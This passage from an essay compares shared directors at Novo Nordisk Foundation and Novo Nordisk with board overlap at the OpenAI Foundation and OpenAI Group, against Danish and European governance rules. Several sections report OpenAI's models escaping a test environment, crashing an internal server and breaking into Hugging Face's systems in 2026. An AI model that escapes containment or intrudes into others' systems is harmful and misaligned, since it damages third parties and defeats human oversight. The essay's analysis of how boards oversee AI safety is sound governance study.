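The disagreement became public on 21 October 2025, when Novo Nordisk announced that its board had proposed adding a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The company's chair, Helge Lund, its vice chair and five independent directors would therefore not stand for re-election at an extraordinary general meeting in November. That left one of the eight directors elected by shareholders, along with four employee representatives. On the same day, Novo Nordisk Foundation proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years, to support the new management and find a successor.

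The foundation's shares make up about 28% of the capital but carry 77% of the votes, so the other investors could not have blocked the change. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was the company's third-largest shareholder, with less than 2% of the company. It said before the meeting that it would abstain but gave no reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

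At the meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors, as Novo Nordisk reported that day. Another candidate, the former Pfizer research chief Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn the evening before. Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025) attributes his withdrawal to personal circumstances unrelated to the company or the foundation.

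Lund told the meeting that he and the foundation had disagreed about governance principles as well as board membership. Gronholt-Pedersen and colleagues reported protests from some investors and concern that Sørensen was gaining too much power. No one had chaired both the foundation and the company before.

Up to this point, the events fit the code's argument for distance quite well. Judging by the foundation's statement, none of its directors had been a full member of Novo Nordisk's board before the meeting, so they were not reviewing their own decisions when they concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the company's board had done badly. They replaced nearly all of the board's shareholder-elected members within a month. What happened next is harder to reconcile with the code, because one of those directors took the job of the chair he had helped to remove.

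### The foundation's own rules

The Novo Nordisk Foundation sets stricter rules for itself than the code does. Its *Novo Group Governance Principles*, approved on 6 November 2025, require the chairs of Novo Nordisk and Novonesis to be independent (principle 2), partly to assure other shareholders that someone without ties to the foundation leads the board. Principle 5 lets a person serve on boards at different levels of the group only if those levels are adjacent. For example, someone can sit on the boards of the foundation and Novo Holdings, but not on those of the foundation and Novo Nordisk.

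Sørensen's new post broke both principles, which allow temporary exceptions only when "strictly necessary". Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* justifies the exceptions by arguing that the need for a chair with deep experience of the group currently outweighs the need for an arm's-length relationship. The foundation approved this document two weeks after announcing its plan to give him the post.

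This explanation is fairly good. It covers the arrangement's drawback, the reason for it, its limit of two or three years and what Sørensen is supposed to accomplish. Sørensen also told investors that the foundation did not want to be so involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. At the November meeting he promised to look after the interests of all shareholders.

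The explanation is weaker on why the experienced person had to be the foundation's own chair. Sørensen could have left the foundation's board while he chaired the company's, or the foundation could have looked for another former executive. He did give up the chair of Novo Holdings so that, according to the foundation's governance FAQ, he would not chair all three levels of the group. But this meant leaving the Novo Holdings board, the only one of the three that principle 5 allowed him to combine with either of the others.

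The document also leaves out a departure from Principle 1, which requires most of the directors elected by a company's shareholders to be independent. After the November meeting, only two of Novo Nordisk's five shareholder-elected directors were independent. One of them, the vice chair Cees de Jong, also chairs Novonesis, though the foundation argues that he meets the definition of independence for listed companies.

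Novo Nordisk had to explain this shortfall under the separate code for listed companies, which recommends that at least half of the shareholder-elected directors be independent. The company promised in its *Corporate Governance Report 2025* to have at least four independent directors after the annual meeting in March 2026. The shareholders elected three more directors in March, and five of the eight are now independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Unlike Lauritzen Fonden's promise to keep reviewing its board, this promise included a number and a date, so anyone could check whether the company kept it.

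### Counting Novo Nordisk Foundation's shared directors

The Novo Nordisk Foundation reports that it follows recommendation 2.3.5, so it did not have to explain anything. In its statement for 2025, it counts three of its ten directors as shared. Two sit on the board of Novo Holdings, and one of them also sits on the board of another subsidiary, New Xellia Group. The third chairs the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), which runs computing facilities.

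Sørensen does not seem to be among the three. He had left Novo Holdings by the end of the year, and Novo Nordisk's *Lars Rebien Sørensen* does not list DCAI among his posts. Yet later in the same statement, the foundation says he is not independent because he chairs Novo Nordisk. In its March 2022 statement, the foundation had also counted a seat on Novo Nordisk's board, then held by an employee representative. Leaving Sørensen out therefore looks like a mistake, and the correct number is apparently four.

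A board of ten may have at most four shared directors, so the foundation still met the limit. It apparently had four before the November meeting too. Sørensen already counted as a shared director because he chaired Novo Holdings, so leaving that post to chair Novo Nordisk did not change the total.

The result could change with how the recommendation is read, because it is unclear whether employee representatives count and whether Novo Holdings is a pure holding company. The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, but the company is also a large investor in its own right, and the foundation's statement includes seats on the company's board. The table is based on the assumption that DCAI's chair was one of the seven foundation directors not elected by employees, which seems likely.

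| Directors and seats counted | Shared before 14 November | Shared after | Most permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten directors, all subsidiaries | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All ten directors, Novo Holdings left out | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Seven directors, all subsidiaries | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Seven directors, Novo Holdings left out | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The method in the first row follows the wording of the recommendation most closely, and the foundation uses it. Under the method in the third row, the foundation would have been over the limit both before and after November. The foundation did not go from following the recommendation to departing from it under any of the four methods, even though the change in who controlled the company was one of the largest in the group's history.

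On paper, the foundation's board had become more separate from its companies since 2022, even though its chair was now leading the most important one. In its March 2022 statement, the foundation reported that four of its nine directors were shared, and that two of the six directors not elected by employees were independent. At the end of 2025, apparently four of ten directors were shared, and four of the seven not elected by employees were independent.

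The count gives every seat equal weight, so an employee representative on Novo Nordisk's board adds as much to the total as the board's chair. It also excludes connections outside the group. Lars Green, who succeeded Sørensen as chair of Novo Holdings, sits on the boards of LEO Foundation and LEO Pharma, according to Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board*. LEO Pharma is not a subsidiary of Novo Nordisk Foundation, so he counts as a shared director there only because of his seat at Novo Holdings.

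The foundation's own principles worked better because a rule about particular seats, such as a ban on the foundation's chair also chairing an operating company, made the problem obvious immediately. But only the foundation's board could enforce the principles, and it made an exception.

### Who could remove the chair

If Novo Nordisk had kept losing ground and some of the foundation's directors had concluded that Sørensen should no longer lead the company, the foundation's board could have removed him, at least on paper. According to the FAQ, a director leaves the room when the board discusses that director's position. Any director can also propose a different chair for the foundation at the yearly election, which needs only a simple majority. At the end of 2025, nine directors would have remained in the room, and apparently six of them had no post in a subsidiary.

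It would have been harder in practice. Sørensen, who chairs Novo Nordisk, also chairs the committee that nominates the foundation's directors, most of whom need a new nomination every year. The same committee chooses the board of Novo Holdings, which manages the group's controlling stake in Novo Nordisk. He has to leave when the committee discusses his own posts, but choosing directors for Novo Holdings does not formally count as discussing him.

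Green is in an especially awkward position. As chair of Novo Holdings, he is supposed to oversee Novo Nordisk on the foundation's behalf, which includes judging Sørensen's performance there. But he also sits on the foundation's board, whose meetings Sørensen leads. An independent chair at Novo Nordisk, as principle 2 requires, would avoid this.

None of this shows that Sørensen has used his position badly. The company was in trouble, he knows it well, and the foundation might have attracted as much criticism if it had done nothing. But if his plan fails, the other foundation directors may be reluctant to say so, because they would have to admit that they were wrong to suspend their own rules for him. The code recommends distance between the two boards to prevent this kind of reluctance.

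### The two boards in 2026

Shareholders re-elected Sørensen as the company's chair at the annual meeting on 26 March 2026. Novo Nordisk also announced that Poul Weihrauch would join the board as an observer and that it intended to nominate him as a director in 2027. The company did not describe him as Sørensen's successor. Under its principles, the foundation has to review its exceptions every year. A term of two to three years would end between November 2027 and November 2028.

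The foundation's board changed as well. Its website, updated after employee elections in May 2026, still lists Sørensen as chair, but Steen Riisgaard, who had been on the boards of Novo Holdings and New Xellia, has left. None of the directors' biographies now mentions DCAI. The foundation's chief legal officer, who is not a foundation director, represents the foundation there. Based on the positions listed on the website, only two of the ten directors, Sørensen and Green, are shared.

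The other eight count as separate under 2.3.5, but four of them are employee representatives. Two work for Novo Nordisk, one for Novonesis and one for the foundation. That leaves only four of the ten directors with no post or job in the group. If the foundation's board had to decide whether to remove Novo Nordisk's chair, two of its eight separate directors would be employees of the company he leads.

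## OpenAI's two boards measured against the Danish rule

The OpenAI Foundation shares nine of its eleven directors with OpenAI Group, the company it controls. Under recommendation 2.3.5, a foundation board of that size could share at most five. Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI boards, as Sørensen chairs both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sits on both OpenAI boards.

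The Danish code does not bind OpenAI, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware set their own conditions after reviewing its 2025 restructuring. One condition is that at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the company's board.

### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The Foundation and the Group have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

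According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation has a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 as $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

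The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. Its 26% stake alone would not normally give it control. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that vote on directors.

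Like the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company with a minority of the capital. But it has to elect directors by voting at a general meeting, where other shareholders can at least object, while the OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the company's directors directly.

The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the stakes are still those of October 2025, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shareholders'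 combined shares. That would require Microsoft's votes, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

### Who sits on each board

When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said it shared the other seven directors to make the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance".

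In July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and safety committee but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

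| Director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Director | Director and chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Director | Director |
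| Robin Vince | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Director, chairs safety committee | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Director, on safety committee | Non-voting observer |

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the deal, also lists eleven Foundation directors, two of whom have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI does not appear to have announced further changes by early December 2026.

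### Applying the count

The last two columns below show how OpenAI could have met the Danish limit, either by taking directors off the company's board or by adding Foundation directors who have no company post.

| Date | Foundation directors | Shared | Most permitted | Directors to take off the company's board | Or separate directors to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
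| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Since September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

OpenAI could have met the Danish limit with fewer departures if shared directors had left the company's board rather than the Foundation's. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. If four of them had left the company's board, only three of the Foundation's eight directors would have been shared. If those four had left the Foundation's board instead, three of its four remaining directors would still have been shared. The Foundation would have met the limit this way only after all seven had left, with Kolter as its only director.

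The July appointments took OpenAI further from the limit, and Christiano's appointment undid that change. The Foundation now has two separate directors instead of one, but four people would still have to leave the company's board to meet the limit, the same number as at the restructuring. The Foundation could instead add eight more separate directors, but that would be awkward because its board would then have 19 members.

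None of the code's ambiguities would change the result. Neither board has employee representatives to include or leave out, and OpenAI Group alone accounts for all nine shared directors. Kolter and Christiano don't count as shared because they are observers, not members, of the company's board.

This much overlap was once common in Denmark, according to Hansmann and Thomsen's data, and it would still be legal there. Taylor could chair both boards because he is not an executive of the company, and Altman could be an ordinary Foundation director. A Danish board in this position would only have to explain why it did not follow the recommendation.

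### Why the holding-company exception would not apply

The exception covers only wholly owned pure holding companies. OpenAI Group does not qualify because other investors held 74% of its shares after the restructuring.

OpenAI Group does not seem to be a pure holding company either. Taylor testified in 2026 that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that does AI research. One could argue that the work happens in companies further down, such as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose deputy general counsel signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit. Even if OpenAI Group were a pure holding company, the exception would not apply, because the outside shareholders want a return on their money, which may conflict with the Foundation's mission.

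### What the attorneys general required

The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California, so both states' attorneys general supervise it. California signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two states set nearly the same conditions. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that both offices made their consent depend on these conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

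| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Met |
| The chair of the safety committee stays off the company's board | Met |
| That chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the board's information | Apparently met |
| By late October 2026, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, have no seat on the company's board | Met, though California's wording leaves some doubt |
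| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Met according to OpenAI's classification, but critics dispute it |
| The company has audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees made up only of independent directors | No public confirmation found |
| Shared directors take yearly training on their duties to each body | No public confirmation found |

Only the fourth condition requires more separation between the boards than OpenAI had at the start. It requires a fixed number of separate directors, whereas the Danish limit depends on the size of the board. Two separate directors are enough under the American condition on a board of any size, but would be enough under the Danish rule only on a board of three. The American condition would therefore have let the Foundation add Vélez and Vince to both boards without needing any more separate directors.

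OpenAI met this condition seven weeks before the deadline by appointing Christiano. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

The wording of the requirement is also ambiguous. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and it now does. But under the California memorandum, at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the committee's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, one of the seven shared directors should have left the company's board, and none has. OpenAI seems to have read it this way at first, since its structure page says that a second director will "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's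 board.

The word could also mean anyone who is a director when the year is up, which would include Christiano. Critics have read it this way, and in 2025 Not For Private Gain even encouraged OpenAI to appoint someone new with relevant expertise. Still, the two readings lead to different boards. If a shared director had stepped down from the company's board as well, eight of the eleven would now be shared instead of nine, which is still three over the Danish limit.

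### Independent of whom?

The independence condition applies to the company's board. To count as independent, a director must not be an employee or manager and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. The condition therefore does not stop an independent director from sitting on both boards.

On its structure page, OpenAI describes every listed director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the company "potentially noncompliant", partly because Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner, and that D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California deal.

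These ties do not prove that any of the four has poor judgment. But at least five of the company's nine directors must be independent, and if Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince all failed the test along with Altman, only four directors would qualify as independent.

Companies normally use a nominating and governance committee to find candidates for their own boards. At OpenAI Group, all the committee's members would also be Foundation directors, because everyone on the company's board is. They could recommend a candidate at a company meeting and then help appoint the same person at a Foundation meeting.

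The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers are supposed to train shared directors to keep the two roles apart. Lawyers who work only for the Foundation would have been a better choice, since the training is partly meant to teach directors when not to think as directors of the company.

### The safety committee

The Foundation can overrule the company on safety and security without dismissing anyone. The safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can require changes or stop a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

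The committee has used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring, that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation still restrains the company, although Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee acted.

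Kolter is also better informed than many separate directors in Denmark. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about safety. A Danish foundation can follow 2.3.5 without giving any of its separate directors this access.

But Kolter is guaranteed access only to what reaches the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

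Staff could help the committee find such problems for itself. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation had not named an executive director by the middle of that year either. The memorandum obliges the company to provide the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides, but nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the company, which would have to pay.

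Only the committee's chair has to be separate from the company, so shared directors can fill the other seats. Christiano's appointment therefore improves the committee more than the condition required. He does not seem to have joined to approve whatever the company proposes. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

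### Whether the power to dismiss is real

Outside safety and security, the Foundation's main power is to choose and replace the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

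Weissman's claim is too strong as a description of the past. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, although he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The two delayed releases are also evidence against the claim. But neither the dismissal nor the delays show that the present board would remove any of its own members from the company's board.

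Suppose the company's board approves a large commercial deal unrelated to safety, and Kolter and Christiano conclude that it damages the mission. They want the Foundation to replace the directors responsible. If this takes a majority of all eleven Foundation directors, they need six votes, so at least four directors who also sit on the company's board would have to join them, perhaps after supporting the deal themselves. Kolter would also have needed four such votes in October 2025, when he was the only one of the Foundation's eight directors not on the company's board. If only five of the eleven directors were shared, the Danish maximum, the other six could make the decision by themselves.

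Not For Private Gain also suggests that the power could do harm. If most Foundation directors were loyal to the company, the power would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Depending on who exercises them, such powers can protect the mission from investors or keep directors from being replaced.

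The reply is that shared directors, when they act for the Foundation, owe legal duties to it, to its mission and to the public it is supposed to benefit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain accepts that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if Foundation directors appointed, or failed to remove, people who undermined the mission.

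This is a serious answer, and the attorneys general can monitor what happens. Under the California memorandum, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. California has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, but it is unclear whether this covers the conduct of the Foundation's directors.

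However, the attorneys general depend on OpenAI for much of their information, and a director's duty is hard to enforce when the complaint is about judgment. In the commercial deal example, the nine shared directors could say, perhaps sincerely, that the revenue will pay for research that advances the mission. Like the Danish Foundation Authority, an attorney general would need a legal ground to intervene, while a majority of separate directors could replace the company's directors because they thought other people would do better.

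## Whether the Danish rule would work at a charity-controlled AI company

OpenAI could meet the Danish limit by taking four directors off the company's board. Danish foundations, however, also have a specialist supervisor, publish explanations every year and control companies whose profits mostly serve the foundations' purposes. A charity that controls an AI company may differ in all three ways, and it may also have to stop the company from doing something profitable.

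### Companies held for income and companies held for a mission

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), by legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, divides companies controlled by nonprofits into two types. An income-generating company, such as Novo Nordisk or Carlsberg, earns money that its parent spends on a charitable mission. A socially oriented company pursues the mission through its own business, and the parent's job is to make sure that it does. The Greyston Bakery, for example, is wholly owned by a nonprofit and employs people who have long struggled to find work.

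The two models carry different risks. An income-generating company may keep profits that its parent needs for grants. A socially oriented company may neglect its mission because pursuing it costs money. For example, a bakery like Greyston could probably earn more by hiring only experienced bakers.

A company can also fit both models. The profits of the clothing company Patagonia pay for environmental causes, and a trust holds its voting shares to keep its production sustainable.

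Eldar and Ørberg class OpenAI before its October 2025 restructuring as socially oriented. In their view, the restructuring moved it toward the income model because it removed the cap on investors' profits, gave the nonprofit a 26% stake and directed the nonprofit's work toward grants for causes such as health. According to Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*, they argued in a 2026 opinion article that OpenAI increasingly resembles European foundation-owned companies, while its competitor Anthropic has a more mission-centred structure.

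Not For Private Gain notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, described the nonprofit similarly in 2026 testimony, calling it a "grantmaking organization". In March the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

But OpenAI Group still has the same mission as its parent, and on safety and security its directors must consider only that mission. A foundation that held the company purely for income would not need a safety committee with the power to stop a profitable product. OpenAI's commercial decisions now seem to fit the income model, while its safety decisions seem to fit the mission model.

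At an income-generating company, a shared director who wants higher profits is usually helping the foundation too, even if the two boards disagree about when to pay dividends. But at a company with a safety mission, higher profits may come from what the parent is supposed to prevent.

### What the rule relies on in Denmark

The Danish Foundation Authority cannot enforce the limit on shared directors, but it can deal with some of the failures that too much overlap might cause. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation whose wholly owned company distributed only 6% of its surplus, half of which went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company was investing in its business and making its own donations. The authority disagreed, saying that the foundation had to use its influence as a shareholder to obtain adequate distributions.

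American supervision is generally weaker. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the Internal Revenue Service mostly checks compliance with tax law, and state attorneys general have limited resources to supervise charities and seldom act. OpenAI is unusual because California and Delaware negotiated detailed conditions with it, including one that lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Another charity that set up an AI company would start without such conditions.

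A safety mission is also harder to supervise than dividends. An official can calculate how much of a company's surplus reached its foundation, but judging whether the company released an AI model too early takes technical knowledge, and the harm may not have happened yet. Eldar and Ørberg think a certifier could check whether a lender serves poor borrowers, but doubt that certification would work for safe AI development. They propose that the parent regularly disclose how its company pursues the mission, and that an authority review these disclosures, investigate where necessary and impose sanctions in clear cases.

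The Danish reporting duty would be easier to copy. When it restructured, OpenAI gave a reason for sharing directors, but none of the attorneys general's conditions requires it to defend the arrangement every year or to describe what it does instead. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked it to use the report to explain how shared directors manage their two sets of duties and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The condition requiring the report mentions only progress toward the mission, so a report could leave this information out.

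Danish guidance also discourages foundation directors from taking bonuses or share pay from the company their foundation controls. OpenAI's conditions set no specific limit on either. OpenAI must have a conflict-of-interest policy but has not published the details. Even the full Danish guidance would not cover some ties at OpenAI, because they come through directors' other businesses. For example, a director whose bank uses OpenAI's products might want early access to a new model, even without owning any OpenAI shares.

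The biggest difference is that the parent of an AI company needs it to serve a safety mission, which the company can fail to do even while it prospers. If a Danish foundation's board is too close to the company, it may tolerate poor management, but the foundation and the company still broadly want the company to prosper.

A charity-controlled AI company may also have no profits to distribute for years. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market burning billions of dollars and asking investors to be patient. A Danish-style duty to distribute profits would do little good during those years. Eldar and Ørberg warn that it could even do harm, because a socially oriented company often needs to reinvest what it earns.

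### Whether the parent can resist investors

A Danish foundation with most of the votes can ignore its company's other shareholders, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Eldar and Ørberg argue that those votes give a foundation much less power when the company depends on the other shareholders for money.

The main example in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) is Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board was formally independent of Microsoft and had the legal power to dismiss him. Microsoft then hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, and many of OpenAI's best researchers would probably have followed them. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for capital, and the board gave way.

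Eldar and Ørberg conclude that the law focuses too much on donors and founders and too little on investors. A donor with no shares in the company usually wants the mission to succeed, and may defend it when others give way. A donor who buys shares becomes a risk, because the parent might then use its control to raise the value of those shares. Eldar and Ørberg would therefore require the parent's directors to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company, and require the parent to disclose who the outside investors are and how much influence they have. They found no country with such rules. The Danish Act instead limits how many seats a founder's family can hold.

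They are probably right about investors, but a donor can have a conflict of interest without owning shares. Elon Musk donated to OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI, which could gain if OpenAI slowed down. A rule that covered only financial interests in OpenAI would not keep him off the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Shared directors can bring investors' concerns to the parent even if they own no shares. A company director has to worry about whether investors will pay for the next data centre. If most of the parent's directors also sit on the company's board, the parent's board will worry about this too.

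Having more separate directors would weaken this influence, but the company would still need money. If Microsoft threatened to withdraw, those directors would have to decide whether the company could survive without Microsoft. Danish foundations rarely face this problem so severely, because most own profitable companies that can pay for much of their own growth.

### Whether a safety mission needs more overlap or less

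Suppose an AI company has promised its customers a new model in March, and a late test suggests that the model can break into computer systems. A delay would cost revenue and might let a competitor release first. Directors who approved the March date have a reason to treat the test as inconclusive. The parent charity's power to stop the release is a stronger safeguard if most of the people deciding whether to use that power did not approve the March date.

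McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at one company does little for public safety if its competitors carry on. Company directors may understand this better than outsiders and could sometimes be right to go ahead with a release. But they could make this argument before almost every release, so a parent that always accepted it would almost never stop one.

OpenAI could reply that shared directors do no harm here, because they have the same duty to the mission on both boards when they make safety decisions.

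This works only if everyone agrees on which decisions concern safety. OpenAI has not publicly defined the category, according to Not For Private Gain. Stopping a dangerous release is clearly a safety decision and setting a subscription price presumably is not, but a military contract or the amount of computing power set aside for safety research could be classified either way. If the company's board treats such a decision as commercial, its members may consider investors' interests, and the Foundation's safety committee may have no right to approve it. Separate directors would be useful for challenging that classification.

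The best argument for shared directors is that the parent needs technical information quickly. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of the company's models, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. By 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models. A parent whose board met four times a year could have missed the whole sequence.

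However, most of the Foundation's directors already sat on the company's board that summer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this gave the Foundation any early warning. Staff well below either board made the important decisions. The Foundation would have learned more from a rule requiring engineers to report such incidents directly to its safety committee.

A seat on the company's board doesn't make someone a technical expert. The OpenAI Foundation's two separate directors are both AI researchers, while its two newest shared directors run banks. The Foundation can therefore have separate directors without giving up expertise. A few shared directors could keep it informed about the company's commercial plans, and separate directors with technical training could judge the company's safety decisions if they get the information they need.

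### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has separated the people who choose some of its directors from its board. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to insulate them from financial interest in the company. The trust's special class of shares lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original design, that number would grow over time and as the company raised more money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected it to reach a majority of the board within four years.

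Like a foundation's directors, the trustees must judge a company's board, although the trust is not a charitable parent like the OpenAI Foundation and does not hold Anthropic as a source of money for grants. They can dismiss a director without reviewing their own work as company directors, but they may be reluctant to admit that they chose the wrong person.

This separation seems to leave Anthropic's trustees without the power to stop a release themselves, which OpenAI's safety committee has. Anthropic describes two roles for the trust, selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the company's leaders or replace enough directors to change the decision, perhaps after the model was already in use.

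Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 made the division of power more complicated. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the structure the company proposed in October. The trust would elect most of the board, while a single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors could therefore buy most of the shares on offer without gaining control of the board or of general shareholder votes.

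In Denmark, one foundation normally holds both powers. At Anthropic, some of the people with the deciding vote on general matters also run the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its flotation, names two co-founders, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, as chief executive and president respectively. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on whether the founders could use their votes to reduce its powers.

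The trust also cannot remove the company's dependence on investors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the flotation and the chipmaker Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. A shareholder with this many ties can influence the company without electing any directors. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, which should make it less dependent on any one investor for a while.

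Under the Danish method of counting, a trust with no members on the company's board would get a perfect score. But the trustees still have to know what is happening at the company and be willing to act on it. The trustees also choose their own successors, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein note, so the trust has the same accountability problem as a Danish foundation, but no public authority designed to supervise it.

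### The European model law

The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025) is a set of rules for foundations that control companies, which lawmakers can adopt in whole or in part. Steen Thomsen and the German law professor Anne Sanders led the project, and Ørberg assisted them. Several Danish foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation, helped pay for it.

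The model law puts a limit on shared directors into statute, where Denmark has only a recommendation.

| Question | Danish law and code | European model law |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the foundation's directors may sit on the company's board? | Fewer than half, or the foundation must explain | No more than half, unless the foundation's charter says otherwise |
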